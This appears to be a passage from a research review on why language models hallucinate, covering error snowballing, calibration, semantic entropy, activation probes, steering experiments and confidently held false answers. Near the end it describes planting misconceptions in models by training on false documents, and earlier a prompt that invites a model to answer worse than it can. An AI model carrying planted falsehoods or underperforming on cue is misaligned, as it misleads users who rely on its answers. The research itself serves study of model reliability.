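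The main test of the theory was how well activations separate true answers from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Summaries showed no basins. On one set of factual questions, separation was about 0.98 in three small models, but only 0.57 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.70 in Mistral 7B. For popular misconceptions, where the theory predicts overlap, these two larger models separated true from false at about 0.94, the reverse of the expected pattern. Separation is also weak evidence for attraction, since two groups of activations can lie apart without anything pulling them there.

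An experiment would contradict Quattrociocchi and colleagues if it showed that models keep to true answers more reliably than to equally likely false ones. The paired cues in *On the Tip of the Tongue* come closest to showing this. Models continued with more certainty after the right token than after a wrong one of the same kind and similar probability. The effect is modest and concerns starts that the models would seldom choose, but it would not occur if true and false continuations were completely symmetric.

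### How one false statement leads to another

A false statement affects the text after it, as the wrong river name did in the Braunschweig example. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4, using three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions written for the study, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. In more than 95% of replies, the first token was "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation.

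When the answer was wrong, the explanation often contained a false claim to support it. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it said no. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when it saw them in a new conversation, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Those claims therefore did not come simply from gaps in what the models had learned.

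The researchers used greedy decoding, so chance did not cause these errors, and raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 did not help. They argue that testing a large number for factors takes more steps than a network can perform before it produces its first token. The models settled on "Yes" or "No" too early, then gave explanations that matched the answer. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models made no mistakes on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong.

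Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a habit of giving the opposite answer could produce a very low score. GPT-4's original accuracy of 16.6% is therefore not a general measure of its ability.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between words. In its example, a mention of *The Lion King* makes the name Elton John more likely later in the text, even where that name is wrong.

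Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long answers from current open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely. Errors could also cluster because some subjects are harder than others, so Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both kinds of claim. The effect remained, though difficult passages within an answer could still account for part of it.

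The 8B model did much better than the smallest model, although the title suggests that larger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the 8B model. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The ratio rises with model size partly because larger models make fewer errors to begin with, but the 8B model's errors also depended more on what it had just written. In one test of long factual answers, the share of unsupported claims from the 32B model rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end.

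Chakrabarti also intervened between claims, using a stronger model to hold back tokens on which it and the generating model showed unusual disagreement. This prevented 21 to 60% of the unsupported claims that would otherwise have followed another unsupported claim. The result suggests that a second error was often avoidable after the first, although part of the gain may come from the stronger model's better information.

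### Noticing and correcting an error

A model can also write that an earlier statement was wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in a few cases. Reasoning models have more opportunity to do this, since a mistake in their thinking does no harm if they correct it before the final answer.

To test for such recoveries, researchers insert errors into a model's reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts an error such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of the model's thinking and checks both the later thinking and the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a similar test of Vision-R1, an open model that reasons about images. The inserted opening thought falsely stated that a boat was far from some potted plants. The model's reasoning followed this claim at first, then identified an inconsistency and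 correctly concluded that the boat was next to the plants. The paper calls such recoveries occasional, and they often drew on general knowledge instead of the picture.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined 15,200 pieces of reasoning from four open models. The models mostly failed to notice their errors as they wrote, and seldom expressed doubt when it was needed. Even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. But they were more likely to leave the wrong path when the researchers inserted a statement of low confidence, given as a percentage.

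A model that notices a problem with its answer may still fail to correct it. *AhaPro* (2026), which tests reasoning with picture puzzles, distinguishes failing to find a better idea after noticing a conflict from finding one but not adopting it. Earlier research it reviews found that models without outside feedback sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.

Another approach is to go back to a point before the error and continue from there. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write their reasoning as separate thoughts so that they could identify a faulty one. With a checker that correctly reported whether the final answer was right, this improved results by 20 to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and results still improved without the checker.

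Training can also make models correct their own mistakes more often, but training them on artificial mistakes does not seem to work. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that this method failed even when the planted errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. It describes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, as the main method for teaching self-correction. Much of this evidence comes from small open models, and the leading models of late 2026 may recover more often.

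### What the draw decides

Akarlar's full results allow a rough estimate of how much depends on chance. Half of the 1,220 completions were false, so predicting whether a completion was false from that rate alone would be right only half the time. Predicting the more common result for each prompt would be right 85% of the time. The other 15% of completions differed from the usual result for their prompt, and only the random draws can explain those. This share would differ for other models and prompts, and it would be zero under greedy decoding.

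The first-token experiments give a second estimate. Sok and colleagues took the two larger Llama 3.1 models, tried every first token that nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 would allow, and completed each answer greedily. For 41% of the 8B model's errors and 37% of the 70B model's, at least one of these first tokens led to a right answer. Drawing a different first token could have avoided those errors, though that token might have been an unlikely one. For the other roughly 60% of errors, no permitted first token led to a right answer when completed greedily.

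An early draw can matter more in a long text, where one false claim can lead to others. Chance explains why one run produces Naypyidaw and another produces Yangon, but the nearly six-to-one ratio of false to true answers to that prompt depends on what the network learned and how well it retrieves that information.

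## Whether the model's probabilities and internal states separate true from false

A language model may hold information about which answers are likely to be false, even when a random draw decides which answer a user sees. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny this when they write that language models lack metacognition entirely. Researchers have looked for such information in the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers and in its internal activations.

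### Adding up the wordings

An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, so comparing individual wordings can mislead. A model that always named the Oker, but split its probability evenly among four wordings, would seem to be guessing because each wording would have a probability of only 0.25. A false answer with one wording at 0.40 could also seem more likely than a true answer with four wordings at 0.15 each, although the true answer's total probability is 0.60.

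An answer can be worded in too many ways to list, so researchers estimate its total probability by sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question 50 times at T = 1. For factual questions, a second language model reduced each response to a short standard answer and grouped the ones that matched. The share of responses in the largest group is the tested model's confidence, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct. If the true share is 70%, an estimate from 50 samples will typically be within about 6 percentage points of it.

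A model is semantically calibrated if these shares match how often it is right.

### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Base training never groups texts by meaning, so it is surprising that it should lead to calibration over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by the training penalty. Suppose that a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.70 on a certain set of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. It could scale down every wording of the favourite answer until they add up to 0.60, and scale up everything else to match. This would reduce its average penalty per question by

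0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its penalty. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that training finds any improvement the network can easily learn.

The adjustment has to start with the first token. To make "the Oker" less likely as a final answer, the network must estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give that answer. This estimate doesn't require having the right answer. It should be easy to make for a question about a capital city and hard for a mathematics problem that takes many steps. The argument also depends on the penalty used in base training, which reward-based post-training replaces. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected calibration in base models that answer directly, and had no reason to expect it after reward-based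 training or when a model reasons in writing first.

They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

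Post-trained models were often overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that this arises when models are trained on preferences between answers. The base model and a version trained to imitate sample dialogues were fairly well calibrated, but a version then also trained on preferences was much worse. This fits the theory, because training by imitation uses the same penalty as base training.

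Base models were underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples reached wrong ones, so the share of samples giving the most common answer was well below its accuracy. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject itself was not the cause.

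Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea of a forecast directly by giving base models a little extra training to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of their own answers. The models that learned to do this well were also better calibrated.

Under Kalai and Vempala's theorem, a calibrated model must hallucinate sometimes. Calibration does not show that a model's probabilities separate true answers from false ones. The hypothetical models X and Y were both calibrated, but only X's probabilities separated true answers from false ones.

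A different metric, AUROC, measures the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model X has an AUROC of 0.70 and model Y has an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Researchers have to compare scores for right and wrong answers to find out which of the two real models resemble.

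### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made this comparison by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They were looking for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

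The method has three steps.

1. The model answers the same question ten times at T = 1.
2. A second language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore form one group when the question asks for France's capital.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals to add up to 1, and calculates

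semantic entropy = −[P(c₁) ln P(c₁) + P(c₂) ln P(c₂) + …]

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the different meanings, and the result is in nats. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and grows as the answers spread more evenly over more meanings. If a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, the program can instead use the share of sampled answers with each meaning, which works about as well.

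Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698. A probe on its activations gave 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different source than the test questions.

Real models are therefore more like X than Y. The tested models had all been post-trained, which often damages calibration, so a model can be consistently overconfident and still give its right answers more probability than its wrong ones.

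### When samples agree

The calculation for the invented question A, with answers at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, is

−(0.40 ln 0.40 + 0.35 ln 0.35 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 1.08 nats

For question B, with answers at 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, the same formula gives about 0.90 nats. The chance that two samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities:

| Question | Semantic entropy | Chance that two samples agree | Chance that they agree on the true answer |
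|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.08 nats | 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 ≈ 0.35 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.90 nats | 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.46 | 0.09 |

The model appears more certain about B on both measures, although its most likely answer is true for A and false for B. When two sampled answers to B agree, the shared answer is false about 80% of the time. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which is related to semantic entropy but takes less compute, would withhold an answer to A in about 65% of runs and to B in 54%.

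Agreement is still a useful sign on average, because a factual question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Independent writers who report a fact correctly give the same answer, so training on their texts concentrates probability on it. A network that has learned nothing about the question has no basis for favoring one plausible answer over another. For example, a model that gives each of 365 birthdays the same probability has an entropy of 5.9 nats. Two of its samples agree with probability 1/365, and ten samples are all different about 88% of the time.

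A model concentrates probability on a mistake that many people repeat, just as it does on a fact. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions it learned from its training text.

The sorting step also causes errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The program put these compatible answers in separate groups, so it reported uncertainty. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also object that the result can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. They let an answer belong partly to several groups, but still measure the spread of meanings.

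The medical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", though it recommends combining the method with other safeguards. That description still seems too generous, because semantic entropy misses any mistake the model repeats.

Reasoning models need a somewhat different test, because their long written reasoning varies widely between samples. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reasoning fixed, adds small random changes to the model's activations just before the final answer, and checks whether the answer changes. A small network trained on the results learns to recognise unstable answers, so the finished detector needs no repeated sampling.

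### Predicting success from the question

A probe can pick up signs of a coming error before the model has written any of its answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of each question. They averaged the activations for questions that a model went on to answer correctly and did the same for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, w, gives a direction, and the score of a new question is its position along that direction:

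score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

In this formula, h is the new question's activations and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The researchers calculated the direction from general trivia questions in TriviaQA, then used it on questions about other subjects. They compared it with a classifier given only the text of the question and with the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each method for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

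| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

For the other five models, the text-only classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA itself. Some questions are harder than others, and a classifier can often detect this from the wording without access to the model. On new subjects, the probe usually did better than the classifier, which is better evidence that it detects something about the model beyond the style of trivia questions.

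Activations may still carry information about mathematics despite the probe's failure on GSM8K. Probes that the researchers trained on a single subject did reasonably well on that subject, but many of them pointed in unrelated directions and did not transfer to other subjects. Activations may therefore contain separate signals that an answer will be right for different kinds of task, rather than one general signal. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar success within programming. Its probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length. Prompt length is a crude measure of difficulty, so a classifier that read the whole task might have come closer to the probe's score.

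One way to rule out question difficulty as the explanation is to compare different answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe on a model's activations 48 tokens into its reasoning, including only cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. A stronger reader of the same text did about as well as the probe across different questions. But the probe still had some success in telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. The main comparison included only 45 wrong answers, so its figures are uncertain.

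### Recall and truth

Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe gave its highest scores to those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. It also gave a very high score to the model's wrong answer for the writer A. A. Milne, which was 1892 instead of 1882. All three are famous, so the probe may measure how much the model has learned about a person more than whether a particular answer is true.

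Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this distinction on 12,293 factual prompts. A model that has learned nothing about a person may complete "was born in the city of" with any plausible city. For a famous person, it may instead complete the sentence with a city that it associates with the name for some other reason. "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago", so a model may write that Obama was born there. (Cheang and colleagues give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a true statement based on the same association, but Obama taught there and studied elsewhere.)

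To separate these cases, the researchers stopped the network from using the name when it computed the next token, and measured how much the probabilities changed. They classed a false answer as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for right answers. In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 false answers were association-driven.

Standard detectors separated association-driven errors from true answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other false answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

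Part of this result is unsurprising, because they classified errors as association-driven when the errors depended on the name as strongly as right answers do. As a check, they also disturbed other parts of the computation, and these errors again behaved like right answers.

The result also shows how an overall score can mislead. A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on the association-driven errors and 0.90 on the rest would score 0.85 on the whole set, because the rest are more numerous. Users may see a higher proportion of association-driven errors than this test contains, since these made up about 29% of the false answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 16% overall.

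### Features for known and unknown names

A probe shows that activations correlate with correct answers. To find out whether the network uses what the probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

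A few features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One known-name feature responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". An unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same features separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name.

The researchers then switched features on by adding a multiple of a feature's direction, d, to the activations at the name:

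new x = x + αd

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. When they altered the parameters so that the network could no longer produce this feature, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model at first declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer after the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline a question about a famous player.

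These experiments are causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the feature and the model's behaviour changed with it. They also suggest a mechanism, since the unknown-name feature weakened the later steps in which the network retrieves facts associated with a name. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have linked an existing signal to declining to answer.

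The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were about twice the normal size of the activations, so the results show what the features can do under strong intervention more than how much they matter in ordinary use.

In 2025, researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names and answers suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of such a person. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess.

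The mechanism also explains one natural hallucination, in which the model credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. Its known-name features were weakly active, presumably because it recognised Karpathy's name. They inhibited the features that make it decline to answer, so it answered even though it lacked the fact. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

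In one test, though, contrary to expectation, switching on the unknown-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan's sport, so other parts of the network must also affect whether it declines.

### Whether a signal amounts to a check

Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that a signal inside the model can correlate with truth even if the model does not check whether its statements are true. Researchers look up the answers and use them to label the examples that train a probe. The model has no such labels when it writes, and it may not use the pattern the probe finds.

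Villuri and colleagues found such an unused signal in the small model that answered "yes" to all their logic questions, even though its output scores usually ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the scores to around the cut-off between "yes" and "no", and accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. The examples changed the ranking relatively little, so most of the gain came from information that the model had already computed but had not used in its answers.

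Probes do not always find information about truth that the output scores miss. Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant had reached a given position. For long routes, the AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the output scores, which suggests that the model had not worked out the position at all.

The reply is correct that none of these signals compares an answer with the world. They all come from training, so a mistake the network learned thoroughly can look like a fact. But the strong claim was that nothing in the model tracks truth or uncertainty, and the experiments on names contradict the part about uncertainty. Gemma and Claude contain features that respond to whether the model has learned about a name and that affect whether it answers or declines. This is a narrow kind of self-monitoring that works without any outside check.

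The evidence that models track truth itself is much weaker. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions it would get wrong and answer those it would get right. It learned to decline 82% of the questions where it had no strong association, but only 33% of those where an association had misled it.

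## False answers given with high confidence

A model can give a false answer a high probability or repeat it in nearly every sample. Such high-certainty hallucinations matter to the dispute because chance in decoding explains very little of them. If 95% of the paths from a prompt end in the same false answer, sampling again will almost always produce it. The explanation must then lie in how the network arrived at those probabilities.

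The invented question C, with answers at 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01, is such a case. Its entropy is

−(0.04 ln 0.04 + 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.22 nats

which is far below the 1.08 nats of question A. Since two samples give the same false answer in about 90% of runs, a consistency check would let through more answers to C than to A or B, and nearly all of them would be false. Ten samples would all give the same false answer in 60% of runs, and semantic entropy would then be zero.

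Real models make errors like this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared each model's greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at T = 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. Question C would meet this definition in about 97% of tests at this temperature. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

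Semantic entropy separated self-consistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. It measures disagreement between sampled answers, so it was bound to do badly on errors that the researchers had selected because the samples agreed. Probes on the models' activations, which do not depend on repeated sampling, scored 0.69 to 0.86 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples. The activations therefore often held some sign of the error even when the samples agreed.

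### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may give a false answer with high confidence because it learned that answer. To exclude this case, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025) used only questions that the model could answer correctly. They gave the model three worked examples before each question, generated one answer with greedy decoding and five at temperature 0.5, and kept the question only if all six matched the reference answer.

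They then asked the same questions after a different prompt, which had one worked example and came in two versions. In the first, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the second, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a hard test. Alice, "the smarter of the two", asks the questions and Bob answers. The second version contains spelling mistakes and a statement that guessing is better than not answering.

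Most answers stayed right. After the child's prompt, Mistral 7B got 691 trivia questions wrong and 18,916 right, an error rate of 3.5%. The researchers measured its certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens
- semantic entropy

For each measure of certainty, the threshold was set where it best separated right answers from errors, using equal numbers of both. Between 10 and 40% of the errors were still on the certain side. For Mistral after the child's prompt, the threshold for first-token probability was 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. These errors occurred on roughly 0.7% of the questions the model could answer, so they are uncommon, but a filter based on certainty would miss them.

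Some errors would pass any certainty threshold by chance, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under both prompts. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of questions that did so under both prompts by the number that did so under at least one. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. The overlap exceeded chance for all the models, so noise alone can't explain these errors. But Llama's least certain errors also overlapped by 18%, so only part of this consistency is specific to high-certainty errors.

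Instruction-tuned models gave wrong answers with higher confidence than base models did. About 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Nakkiran and colleagues also found overconfidence in post-trained models, which include instruction-tuned ones.

Some of the answers marked as errors are correct. The paper gives six examples, one from each model. In one, Gemma gives "species richness" as the term for the number of different species in an area. That is correct, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". In another, the model names Molly Parker as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, who played her in the original series. Correct answers tend to have high probability,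 so marking mistakes would be concentrated among the high-confidence errors and inflate their share.

### Four classes of hallucination

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025) divides hallucinations by whether the model encodes the fact and whether it gives its false answer with high certainty.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
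| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The class names can mislead. "Hedging" here means low certainty, whatever the wording, and an "uninformed guess" may be a false claim that the model learned thoroughly. Question C could belong to either class in the high-certainty column, because we cannot tell from its probabilities whether the model has stored the true answer. The researchers assumed that a model lacked a fact if all six of its answers were wrong, which is a rough test, since Gekhman and colleagues found signs of stored facts that did not come up in 1,000 samples.

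When the models hallucinated about facts they had learned, they did so with high certainty in 9 to 43% of cases. The share depends heavily on how certainty is measured. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it was 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy.

The researchers tested their division of errors, based on whether the model had the relevant fact, by trying to correct the errors with steering. They shifted the model's activations in the direction from the average for hallucinations to the average for right answers. Ferrando and colleagues had similarly shifted activations along a direction for known and unknown names. Steering adds no facts, so it should work only if the model already has them. It corrected up to 22% of errors where the model had the fact and under 8% where it did not.

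The difference supports the division and the view that some errors are failures of recall. It is weaker evidence that the steering direction represents truth. The model normally answers the first group of questions correctly, so almost any disturbance might restore some right answers. Steering also failed to correct about four in five of these errors.

### Playing the weaker student

The Alice and Bob prompt casts doubt on whether these errors occur "despite" knowledge. If the text before the answer describes Bob as a weaker student taking a very hard test, a wrong answer may be a likely continuation, and a model that produces one is predicting the text well. The network may have retrieved the correct fact and still given high probability to a wrong answer that suits Bob. This supports the one-process view, because the prompt makes a false answer likely without any failure in the sampling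 step.

Simhi and colleagues describe the prompt as implicit permission to perform worse. For the follow-up, they also wrote neutral prompts, such as an instruction to be accurate and not to speculate. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly.

| Model | TriviaQA, neutral | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, neutral | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
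|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The scene with Bob increased errors by an eighth to a third, so role-playing can account for only a small part of them. According to the prompt, most students get at most 75% right. A model that fully played Bob would therefore miss at least a quarter of the questions, and none of these models did. The 9 to 43% range comes entirely from the neutral prompts.

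Sensitivity to the prompt may explain many of the remaining errors. The knowledge test gave the model three worked examples and the later prompts gave one, so the model was continuing a different text even when the instructions were harmless. Some of the known answers may also have been only slightly more probable than a rival. An answer with a probability of 0.60, against a single rival at 0.40, would pass the six-answer test about 16% of the time, and a small change could make the rival more probable. Such small changes explain hesitant errors better than confident ones, which require the false answer to become much more probable than the true one.

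The researchers also produced all these errors deliberately, which they name as a main limitation. Errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

### Larger models in 2026

The models in both studies had 7 to 27 billion parameters and were well behind the leading models of 2026. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model has to choose between the two names. The researchers also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist.

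| Model | Thinking | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model had both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53% |

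Gemini's shares are high partly because it had both facts right for more than 97% of all questions. It also helped write the questions, which may have favoured it. Claude with low thinking chose wrongly on 19% of the questions where it had both facts right and on 40% of the others. Missing facts made errors more likely but did not cause most of them. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors.

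Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations that override the deciding fact. In their example, a description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, yet the model chooses Einstein over Fermi because the theory is so closely tied to Einstein's name. Errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a general preference for famous people does not explain the results. The researchers could not count the associations because the training text is not public.

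This shows that leading models also give false answers about facts they have stored, as the recall view predicts. The researchers tested uncertainty only on Llama 3.1 8B, so the result doesn't show how certain the leading models were. In Llama, semantic entropy separated right from wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated answers by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On a test of very hard science questions, the model's answers were wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of the samples agreed. The data came from runs by students on a university course, with no record of the exact model versions. Some of the agreement was about an answer's position in the list rather than its content.

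Althoubi's own experiment compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same parameters. It measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, which is 0.51 for question A and 0.98 for question C. Thinking raised this probability in all ten comparisons, including from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of competition mathematics problems. Thinking also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. The models therefore made fewer errors with thinking, but sampling again was less likely to expose the errors that remained.

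### Common misconceptions

People have long repeated that ostriches bury their heads in the sand and that carrots greatly improve night vision. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses both as examples of myths for testing models. Such myths can be likely paths for the same reason as the popular mistake in question B. *CHORD* (2026) notes that the fluent, common answer may be the false one. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, consists of questions that tend to elicit such myths. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and similar models answered many of these questions falsely and with confidence, though those models are several generations old.

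Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, planted misconceptions in eight models by training them on false documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the planted falsehood 95.8 to 100% of the time when asked directly. But in a game where they had to use factual answers to choose a card, they made choices based on the falsehoods only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. A falsehood can thus dominate the paths from one kind of prompt but have little influence on the paths from another.

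The one-process view explains misconceptions best, because training raises the probability of a false claim in the same way it raises the probability of a true one. Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not cover this cause of error. Repeating a misconception can be a failure of recall only if the network has stored the correction as well as the myth.

Misconceptions probably do not account for most repeated errors, although Tan and colleagues suggest them as a possible cause. In their data, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Popular myths should produce more shared errors than this, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. The overlap may be low partly because the larger Llama model had learned more of the true answers.

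### False premises

The falsehood can also come from the question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests that presupposed the claim to five different degrees, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% of those in the most demanding requests. Reasoning made the models somewhat more accurate overall, but also less likely to give a neutral reply.

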